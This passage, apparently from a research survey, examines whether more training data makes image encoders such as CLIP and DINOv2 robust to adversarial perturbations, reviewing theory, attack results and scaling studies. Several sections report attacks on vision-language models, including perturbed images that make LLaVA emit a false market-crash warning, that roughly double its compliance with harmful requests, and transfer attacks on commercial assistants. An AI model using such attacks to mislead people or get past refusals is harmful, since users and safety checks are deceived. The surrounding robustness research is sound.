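The radii are in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.25 is enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1/255. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD left the 48% figure almost unchanged, so it is probably not a result of weak attacks. The filtered set had as many images as the original, so robustness under ordinary training rose by more than 40 points without additional examples. However, this does not provide a way to make web data safe, because the filter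 itself came from adversarial training.

For their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as some other class, then labeled it as that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels. When the new classes were random, the network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter variant, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so that a network relying on the visible content would always be wrong on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the stricter variant. The perturbations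 therefore contained patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs.

Critics have questioned how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains. Gabriel Goh showed that robust features leaking into the perturbed images could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. Leakage can't explain the result of the stricter variant, in which robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features, since a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights, and points out that the theory of Ilyas and colleagues leaves them out. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist, but argue that fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training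 explicitly discourages their use.

A more serious gap for web-scale models is that these patterns come from small, carefully selected datasets. A faint pattern that marks frogs in CIFAR-10 may be an accident of how the images were collected. More varied data might remove it, though more data from the same source would not. If variety were enough, a model trained on images from across the internet should be noticeably more robust, but CLIP shows little sign of this.

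### Pretraining on unlimited tasks

The same conflict between accuracy and robustness appears in a simplified model of pretraining, in which a transformer learns from many tasks and then has to solve new ones by in-context learning. It learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, called demonstrations, without changing its weights. The theory uses linear transformers, which omit the softmax step of normal attention and are much easier to analyse.

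*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (ICLR 2026) showed that a single-layer linear transformer can transfer robustness in this way. After adversarial pretraining on varied classification tasks, it resists attacks on new tasks using only unaltered demonstrations. The analysis allowed only two feature strengths and bounded an average score instead of accuracy. Kumano's 2026 follow-up, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, removes both restrictions and adds a theorem about ordinary pretraining.

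In Kumano's setting, each task is to separate two Gaussian clouds, rotated at random from one task to the next. The model receives N unaltered demonstrations and a query that an attacker has moved by a limited ℓ2 distance. With enough layers, adversarial pretraining on T tasks gets within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest error any classifier could have under attack. Ordinary pretraining generally doesn't reach that level, and a fixed gap remains even with infinitely many tasks and demonstrations.

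The reason is that an attack changes which weights are best. Suppose the signal in direction i has size μᵢ and the noise has variance λᵢ. The best weight is μᵢ/λᵢ for unaltered inputs and μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) under attack, where τ grows with the perturbation radius.

In a small example, one direction has a signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and a second has a signal of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001. The best weights for unaltered inputs are 1 and 100, which give about 99.95% accuracy. An attacker who can move the input by 0.2 can reduce accuracy to about 0.3% by pushing it along the second direction. A classifier that ignores the second direction is right on only 84% of unaltered inputs, but an attacker with the same limit can reduce that only to 79%. More data would bring an ordinary learner closer to the fragile classifier's weights of 1 and 100.

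If the noise is equal in all directions that carry signal, the two formulas give proportional weights, and Kumano's gap disappears. The Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues have equal noise of this kind, and ordinary data eventually suffice there, although their attacker works under an ℓ∞ limit. So the plain-data version holds there because of this special property. Photographs probably lack it, since some of their patterns are strong and noisy while others are faint and reliable.

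Kumano also finds a counterpart to the robust-training result. To get equally close to the best possible error, one demonstration is enough when inputs are unaltered, but the number needed grows with √d when they are attacked.

Experiments on real images give the theory weaker support. Kumano trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On tasks from the photograph collection Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, which is only slightly above the 50% that a model would score under any attack by always giving the same answer, since the two classes are equally common. Kumano notes that nobody knows yet how useful the approach is at the scale of modern pretraining.

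### Fragile solutions among equally accurate ones

In Kumano's setting, accuracy and robustness conflict. Other theorems concern data on which some networks are both accurate and robust, but gradient training still produces a fragile one. These theorems differ greatly in how much data they cover.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They rely on an earlier result about what happens if ordinary training continues after the network has classified every training example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down to those of a solution, or at least a candidate for a solution, of this problem:

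minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ stands for the weights and N(x) is the network's output. Training thus leads towards the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1. Small weights don't guarantee that inputs are far from the decision boundary.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, half in each class. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, of size √d, in a different position. A robust network can assign one neuron to each input and give every neuron a negative bias, which keeps it well below its threshold on all the other inputs. Flipping an answer then takes a perturbation of at least about √d/2, which is 50 when d is 10,000. A second network halves the weights and sets the biases to zero. It gives every input the same score as before, but each input now sits exactly at the threshold of all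 the other neurons. An attacker can slightly activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once, so a perturbation of about 2.8 flips the answer, however large d is. The second network has smaller weights, so it is a better solution to the minimisation problem.

Vardi and colleagues prove that for m nearly perpendicular training examples in d dimensions, a single perturbation of size around √(d/m) flips the network's predictions on all of them, even though a robust network would withstand perturbations of around √d. This holds for any network width.

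Their theorem covers only small datasets, however. It allows at most about d/3 examples, where d is the number of input dimensions, and fewer than roughly √d if the inputs are random. For images with 150,528 colour values, the limit is about 50,000 examples in the best case. The theorem also concerns attacks on the training examples, not new ones. An extension covers larger datasets, but only if few examples end up with a score of exactly 1, which is hard to know in advance. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 for 1,000 dimensions), a small perturbation still flipped the predictions for at least 92% of the training set. The labels were random, so there was no rule to learn and the networks had memorised their examples.

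Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The number of training examples can range from about k·(ln d)² to a ceiling that grows faster than any power of d. For 150,528 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, the ceiling is about 90 trillion by their formula, far more than any image collection contains. Throughout this range, the trained network classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of around √(d/k) flips its answer on almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of √d/8.

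The trained network is fragile because it responds to all k cluster directions at once, so an attacker can combine small changes along each. Frei and colleagues point out that, for tight clusters, copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust to perturbations of around √d. The training data therefore contain all the information needed for robustness.

The theorem allows for abundant examples but limits their variety, because the number of clusters must be well below the number of dimensions, d. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and the noise has standard deviation 1/√d, the condition allows only about 300 clusters at 150,528 dimensions, and fewer with more noise. Images from the internet surely fall into far more clusters than that.

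The theorem in *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) places no upper limit on the amount of training data. The paper models each input as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise, which is a common model for images and text. The label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns present. A network with one hidden layer reaches near-perfect clean accuracy after a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension d. Its robust accuracy against small perturbations is close to zero and stays there even with infinitely many examples and a very long training run.

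At each step, gradient descent moves every neuron slightly in the direction that best fits the labels on average, and this direction includes a trace of every pattern in the dictionary. A neuron therefore learns one or a few patterns properly but also accumulates a "dense mixture", a tiny weight on each of the others. The mixture hardly matters on a normal input, which contains only a few patterns. But an attacker can add a very small amount of every pattern, so that the tiny weights add up. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron almost unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification and prove that the network is then almost perfectly robust to perturbations of the same size.

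This is the clearest counterexample to the plain-data version, but it depends on a very specific set-up in which the hidden layer's biases follow a schedule fixed in advance and the patterns occur independently of each other. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar behaviour in real image networks. In a ResNet-34, a much deeper network, most neurons had similar weights after ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary training and above 42% after adversarial training.

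In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) show more exactly what the fragile networks learn by following gradient descent step by step on perpendicular clusters like those of Frei and colleagues. They prove that each neuron's weights approach an average of the cluster centres, whereas a robust network would have a separate neuron for each centre.

Their remedy is to train as usual but with finer labels. A network trained to name the cluster instead of just the class learns the centres separately, and the two-class classifier built from it withstands perturbations of around √d. Finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues report similar findings, for example that splitting the class "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may help.

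On this account, the labels in ordinary training lack detail, and more examples with the same coarse labels would not supply it. Captions are far more detailed than CIFAR-10's ten class names, so CLIP, which is trained on captions, should benefit if the result carried over directly. CLIP's fragility suggests that the result doesn't carry over directly, or that captions still omit most of the distinctions needed for robustness. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and CLIP's image encoder has many.

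## Direct attacks on CLIP and other pretrained image models

OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so anyone can run a white-box attack on the model. These attacks test the plain-data version of the claim on real photographs and deep networks, which most of the theorems don't cover. Image changes that people can't see reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero, and chatbots that use CLIP to process images have the same weakness.

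### Misleading text

In March 2021, OpenAI described an attack on CLIP that takes only a pen and paper. If someone writes "iPod" on a note and sticks it on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack and traces it to neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One of them responds to both pictures of piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that the model was learning to read and suggesting the attack.

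A person who sees the note still calls the fruit an apple, so CLIP's answer is wrong. But the change is large and obvious, and Fort argued that it should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. Typographic attacks also differ from traditional ones in how they relate to training data. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so a model that reads those words gets a lower training loss. More data of the same kind would probably make typographic attacks work better.

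Fort's tests suggest that CLIP's vulnerability to pasted text is partly separate from its vulnerability to pixel perturbations. In one example, a pasted label made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and Fort then perturbed the picture towards "automobile". CLIP's confidence in "automobile" reached 98% when every pixel could change and 96% when only pixels outside the label could. When Fort changed only the pixels on the label, perturbations of the same maximum size often failed to change the answer, though this may be because the label covers little of the picture.

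### A single colour step

Systematic measurements came with the first attempts to defend CLIP. In 2022, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet pictures perturbed at a radius of 1/255, and later papers kept this radius as a standard test. It is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, ran ten steps of PGD at this radius against the original CLIP on 16 collections of images, including these:

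| Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 0.7% |
| STL-10 | 96.4% | 11.0% |
| Caltech101 | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0% | 0.02% |
| Average of all 16 | 61.5% | 2.7% |

STL-10 is an easy dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, nine of them the same, so the small number of classes can't explain why more STL-10 images are still classified correctly under attack. STL-10's images are sharper, which may help.

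Random changes do far less harm than changes chosen by an attacker. When Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to unattacked images, average accuracy stayed at 61.6%. CLIP therefore tolerates random noise four times as large as the adversarial perturbations that break it.

Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the few correct answers that remain at 1/255 may overstate CLIP's robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP ViT-L/14 with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, using 100 steps each. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 0.0% on ImageNet and on 12 of 13 other datasets, including STL-10, where clean accuracy was 99.3%. It was 0.1% on the remaining dataset, which consists of sketches. At 4/255, it was 0.0% on all 14 datasets. One of them consists of tissue images with only two possible labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. CLIP's accuracy on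 that dataset fell from 52.0% on clean images to 0.0% under attack.

CLIP copes much better with natural distribution shifts (changes in the test data that no attacker chose) than with attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CLIP that takes larger images. Its clean accuracy was 76.6% on ImageNet, 89.1% on a variant of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and 77.5% on photographs that earlier models tended to get wrong. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was 0% on ImageNet and on all five variants that they attacked. Training on varied web data evidently helped CLIP recognise objects in paintings and cartoons, but it didn't protect the model from barely visible changes to photographs.

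### From the encoder to the language model

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain CLIP or a similar encoder. In the open model LLaVA, CLIP's encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a small layer converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model never receives the pixels, so if an attacker changes the picture to make its vectors resemble those of a different scene, the language model has little information about what the picture actually shows.

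In an early experiment, Fort altered a picture of an airplane until CLIP classified it as a deer, then replaced the class names with long descriptions. CLIP matched the picture with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" instead of "vehicle that flies in the air". The attack transferred less reliably to vague descriptions than to synonyms, but the result suggests that it moves the image's vector towards a general concept of a deer, which a language model could then describe without relying on the class name.

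Schlarmann and colleagues measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255. In a targeted attack, they tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact messages, such as a false warning that financial markets were crashing. At 2/255, they succeeded with all 25 images for each message. The attack used 10,000 steps per image and succeeded much less often with 500.

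Two further results point to the encoder as the source of the weakness. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images perturbed to mislead OpenFlamingo also cut LLaVA's captioning score, which measures agreement with human captions, from 115.5 to 25.5. When they replaced only LLaVA's encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, its accuracy on VQAv2 under perturbations of up to 2/255 rose from 2.9% to about 41%.

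Attackers can also exploit the encoder to get around a language model's refusals. LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when they came with an unaltered image, and with 24 when Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed the image at 16/255. With an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, the same attack barely increased compliance. They call this test preliminary because a stronger attack might succeed more often.

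Results for other vision-language models look milder, but the attacks were also weaker. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) attacked a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. At 2/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 87.4% to 80.4%, and Llama's from 42.8% to 36.2%. Fox and colleagues used just five PGD steps of 0.5/255 at this radius, so a pixel value needed at least four of them to reach the limit. They also ran the models at half precision, which Schlarmann and colleagues say weakens the attack. Both versions of LLaVA use a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, so the large difference between their results probably comes mostly from the weaker attack and more lenient marking of answers.

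Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by fewer points at some radii. But Llama started from a much lower score than LLaVA, well below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how Fox and colleagues set it up. At a radius of 2/255, Llama lost about 15% of its original accuracy, compared with 8% for LLaVA. Llama's accuracy also rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 36.2% at 16/255. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise with the radius, because an attacker can reuse every perturbation that worked at the smaller one, so the attack must have missed perturbations that work.

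Google's PaliGemma uses SigLIP, Google's counterpart to CLIP, as its image encoder. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked only this encoder, for 50 steps at 3/255. They pushed the image's vectors away from their original direction without aiming at any particular answer. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 82.4% on yes/no questions and from 77.1% to 51.8% on open-ended ones. With a different attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, accuracy fell to 71.0% and 32.7%. Attacking only the encoder leaves out the question and the language model, so an attacker who used the whole model's gradients could presumably do more damage.

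A larger language model doesn't seem to make up for a fragile image encoder. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which found that neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution made vision-language models more robust.

### Is DINOv2 harder to attack?

Unlike CLIP and SigLIP, Meta's encoder DINOv2 learns from images alone, and some researchers think this makes it more robust. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each detector had a frozen encoder with a small trained classifier on top. White-box PGD at 8/255 succeeded 100% of the time against the detectors whose encoder was CLIP or Swin, but only 62% of the time against the one that used DINOv2. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it a smoother loss, without the sharp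 gradients that PGD exploits.

If they are right about the gradients, the result may mean that fewer perturbations fool DINOv2, or only that PGD has more trouble finding them, as happened with the published defences whose gradients were useless to an attacker. Musso and colleagues used only 14 steps, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Belousov and colleagues attacked a small version of DINOv2 with 50 steps. At a radius of 3/255, less than half that of the detector test, its accuracy at classifying everyday photographs fell from 94.9% to 0.0%. The encoder also failed at other tasks. Its score for finding matching pictures of landmarks fell from 84.5% to 0.5%, and its error in judging distances within a room grew more than elevenfold. Belousov and colleagues call a shared encoder a single point of failure because its weakness can affect every system built on it.

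The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since the tasks differ and the versions of DINOv2 probably do too. It may be harder to make a generated image pass as real than to make a dog pass as a cat. But the 62% figure is only weak evidence that DINOv2 is more robust in general, until someone repeats the detector test with a longer and more varied attack.

### Current commercial and open models

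The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish the weights, so outside researchers use black-box attacks, transferring perturbations from public encoders to the target. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues did this in *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026) with several public encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They altered each picture so that these encoders would represent it like a second, unrelated picture. They counted the attack as a success if another language model judged the target model's caption for the altered picture similar enough to its caption for the second one.

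| Target model | Success rate on ImageNet pictures | Success rate on ObjectNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Average of six open models | 76.2% | 59.6% |

The language model that judged the captions could have been too lenient. But when Shahgir and colleagues ran an older attack on the open models under the same rules, it succeeded on at most 1.2% of pictures, so the judge seldom accepted unrelated captions as matches.

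The radius was 16/255, much larger than in the white-box tests, and a careful viewer might well notice the change. Success drops quickly at smaller radii. In a weaker version of the attack that used three public encoders, the average success rate on the open models fell from 69.0% at 16/255 to 25.4% at 8/255. Shahgir and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and more reasoning might change the results.

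Transfer works best when the target's encoder resembles the public ones, so the table doesn't rank the models by robustness. GPT-6.1 Sol may have a lower figure only because its encoder is less like them. A white-box attack on any of these models would probably succeed far more often. Fox and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which a transfer attack misled Google's Bard on 22% of images and OpenAI's GPT-4V on 45%. This kind of attack has therefore worked on commercial models for at least three years, but that study used different images and a different test of success, so the figures can't be compared to tell whether models have become more or less robust since then.

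### Whether data is the cause

Ordinary training on 400 million images was not enough to make CLIP robust. Whether more images would help is much harder to tell from these attacks, because they reduce accuracy to 0.0%, and a model that was somewhat more robust might score the same. Suppose ten times as much data doubled the perturbation needed to fool the model on a typical image, from 0.5/255 to 1/255. Both models would still score zero at 4/255. Tests at 1/255 or below, where CLIP still gets some images right, would be more likely to detect the improvement, as would measuring the smallest perturbation that changes each answer.

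Comparing these encoders doesn't isolate the effect of data either. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images, but they also differ in size and training objective, and researchers attacked them on different tasks, at different radii and for different numbers of steps. The developers of the commercial models haven't disclosed their encoders' training data. To test whether a shortage of data causes the fragility, researchers would need to run the same strong attack on models that differ in their training data and as little else as possible.

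## Comparisons of image models pretrained on more and less data

If ordinary data makes models robust, models pretrained on more of it should be less vulnerable to attack. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) came close to a controlled test of this. They took network designs that Google had pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes and ran the same white-box attack on every version. With more data, some designs withstood the attack better and others worse, though all got much better at recognising paintings and embroidery. Later comparisons cover more models and far more data, but they are either less controlled or don't use worst-case attacks.

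### The same designs at three dataset sizes

The smallest dataset was the standard ImageNet training set, with 1.3 million images. The others were ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million, and Google's JFT-300M, with 300 million. Every model was then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet, so all of them chose between the same 1,000 classes.

The designs were either ResNets, which are convolutional networks, or vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The attack used eight steps of PGD with a radius of one grey level, or 1/255, on 1,000 test photographs. The table lists three of the designs with their accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

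| Model and test | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, under PGD | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16, under PGD | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-101x1, under PGD | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ViT-B/16, on ImageNet-R | 21.9% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16, on ImageNet-R | 17.9% | 40.6% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-101x1, on ImageNet-R | 23.0% | 30.4% | 45.5% |

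The ViT-B/16 result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that more data alone improves robustness. With more pretraining data, its clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 85.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet-R more than doubled, but its robust accuracy fell by more than 60%. ViT-L/16, which has the same design but 307 million parameters instead of 86 million, gained 7 points in accuracy under attack, compared with 47 points on ImageNet-R.

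Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that pretraining on larger datasets improves adversarial robustness. In their experiments, more data usually helped compared with ImageNet alone, but robustness did not rise steadily with dataset size. Averaged over the eight designs they attacked, robust accuracy was 10.6% with ImageNet alone, 14.9% with 12.8 million images and 13.9% with 300 million. The overall gain from the smallest dataset to the largest came from the four ResNets, whose average rose from 6.2% to 14.7%, while the average of the four vision transformers fell from 15.1% to 13.1%. Going from 12.8 million to 300 million images helped four designs and hurt the other four.

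The PGD attack was also limited by its small steps. Each step moved a colour value by an eighth of a grey level, so a value reached the limit only if all eight steps went the same way. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tried a cruder attack that takes a single full-size step. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the largest ResNet gained 19 points under this attack, compared with 7 under PGD. All six designs that gained under PGD gained considerably more under the cruder attack. A stronger attack than eight-step PGD might therefore shrink the remaining gains further, but how much is unknown without running it.

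### Up to 940 million images, with a stronger attack

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used AutoAttack as well as 40 steps of PGD in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. The smallest radius they tested was 0.001 on a 0-to-1 colour scale, or about a quarter of one colour step. Many of the models still classify some images correctly at this radius. All the models below had their final training on standard ImageNet.

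| Model | Extra pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | none | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl | 100 million | 80.3% | 23.0% | 6.5% |
| ResNet50-swsl | 940 million | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | none | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | none | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |

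The first three models are convolutional networks with about 25 million parameters each. The two with extra pretraining were more accurate on clean images than the one without it, but less robust. Shao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on larger sets of clean images does not significantly improve adversarial robustness. The pretrained networks were also trained by a different method, which used partly unlabelled or loosely labelled images, so their lower robustness may not be due to the data itself.

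The three vision transformers at the bottom of the table, which all have about 87 million parameters, complicate that conclusion. ViT-B/16, pretrained on 14 million images, did almost twice as well under AutoAttack as DeiT-B/16, which was trained only on ImageNet, with heavily altered images. But ViT-SAM-B/16, also trained only on ImageNet, did better still. Its training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, is designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Changing the training method on the same 1.3 million images therefore made a difference of 39 points, more than any difference in the table that could be due to data.

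The choice of attack can change which of two models appears more robust. Under PGD, Swin-S, another transformer, had a robust accuracy of 40.0%, compared with 24.9% for the small convolutional network ResNet18. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S had 7.9% and ResNet18 had 14.3%. This is a good reason not to rely on differences of a few points in the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose PGD used a fifth as many steps.

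### CLIP against models trained on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) measured the smallest perturbations that fooled CLIP and models that had the same kinds of image network but were trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images.

DeepFool is a white-box attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves the image towards it. Its median smallest successful perturbation was 0.0020 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about half a colour step, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 0.0002, a tenth as large, for the CLIP version. Two black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs gave a similar ratio, with medians of about 0.027 for the ImageNet model and 0.003 for CLIP. Under three other white-box attacks, CLIP's median was between a third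 and a half of the ImageNet model's, though rounding to three decimal places makes those ratios imprecise.

The order reversed when Wang and colleagues prepared perturbations on a substitute model, a ResNet-152. Fooling CLIP then took larger changes than fooling the ImageNet-trained network. This is probably because the substitute resembled the ImageNet model more closely, so the results are only weak evidence that CLIP is more robust.

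Some of the tenfold gap comes from which images the medians include. They cover all test images, and those that a model misclassifies before any attack presumably count as needing no perturbation. CLIP's clean accuracy with this network was 59.9%, so about 40% of its values would be zero. If the images that each model classifies correctly are ranked from easiest to hardest to attack, CLIP's median falls only about a sixth of the way up its ranking. The ImageNet model's clean accuracy was 76.1%, so its median falls about a third of the way up, further from the easy end than CLIP's.

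A larger CLIP network, ResNet50x16, had a clean accuracy of 70.7%, much closer to the ImageNet model's. Its median under DeepFool was 0.0005, a quarter of the ImageNet model's instead of a tenth. With the ViT-B/16 design, CLIP's median was a little under a quarter of its counterpart's. CLIP is probably more fragile in these tests, but by a factor closer to four than to ten.

The two models were also trained on different tasks. The ImageNet model learned from labelled photographs of the same 1,000 classes used in the test, while CLIP had to recognise those classes zero-shot from sentences. The boundary between two similar dog breeds may lie closer to the photographs if a model was never trained to separate those breeds. Poorly chosen sentences are unlikely to fully explain CLIP's result, since Wang and colleagues also optimised the wording automatically and found the same median of 0.0002.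 Still, the comparison would be fairer if both models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, as in the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to the absence of adversarial examples from its pretraining. That may explain why CLIP is fragile, but it can't explain why CLIP is more fragile than the ImageNet models, whose ordinary training didn't include adversarial examples either.

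Text written over an image is one case where web pretraining seems to have added a weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class several times across each ImageNet test picture. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 predicted that class on 0.03% of the pictures. CLIP's ResNet-50 did so on 40%, and the two larger CLIP ResNets on 44% and 50%.

By contrast, Fox and colleagues tentatively suggest that a larger pretraining set may help explain why Llama 3.2 Vision lost fewer points than LLaVA under attack. They compare only two models, which also differ in how they connect the image encoder to the language model, so the comparison offers little evidence about the effect of pretraining set size.

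### A trend across 36 models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They averaged the attack success rate over six kinds of altered image and fitted a line to the results:

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

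Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a success rate about 3.2 points lower. But models with more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters in the fit, the result was:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images is an 18,000-fold increase, or about 4.3 tenfold steps. This lowers the success rate by about 13.5 points according to the first formula, but by only about 2 according to the formula that separates out model size. In the latter formula, the models' range in size, from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, accounts for a difference of about 27 points.

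The two slopes for data are consistent if a model trained on ten times the data typically had about 1.6 times as many parameters. The extra parameters would then account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points. Someone who trains a larger model on more data may well see the full 3.2 points, but little of that would come from the data alone.

However, the figure of 0.46 may be too low. Zimmerli and colleagues tested two CLIP models with identical networks, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. The same project had collected both sets of images. The average success rate was 27.1% for the smaller set and 24.3% for the larger, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. One pair of models is not conclusive, but the result suggests that the fit across all 36 models understates the effect of data.

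Differences in data quality could be hiding the effect of more data. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for models trained on images gathered automatically from the web and models trained on other collections. In both groups, the attack success rate fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data, but it was about 7 points higher for web data at any given dataset size. Since the web collections are also the largest, pooling the models makes data seem less useful than it is within either group. The separate lines don't adjust for model size, so they overstate the effect of data somewhat. Factors other than the amount of data also matter a lot. The largest version of DINOv2 had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images, while the best SigLIP models needed about 155 times as many to come close.

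### What those attacks were

None of these numbers describes worst-case perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues altered the images in the following ways:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture
- objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- standard corruptions such as blur, noise and fog
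- the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, but the alterations don't depend on the model's gradients or its answers. Many are also large and obvious. They are more like a difficult set of test pictures than like PGD, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether their trends hold for attacks that use gradients. The two CLIP models with identical networks would be good candidates for that test.

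Among these alterations, more data helped by far the most on ImageNet-R and much less on corruptions. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections contain paintings and drawings, but few pictures with the artificial noise and blur of the corruption tests.

They also showed six people some of the patterned images and had them choose one of ten classes for each. Each person saw 25 images at each strength of the pattern, so each human average below comes from only 150 answers. The pattern's opacity runs from 0 to 255.

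| | No pattern | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
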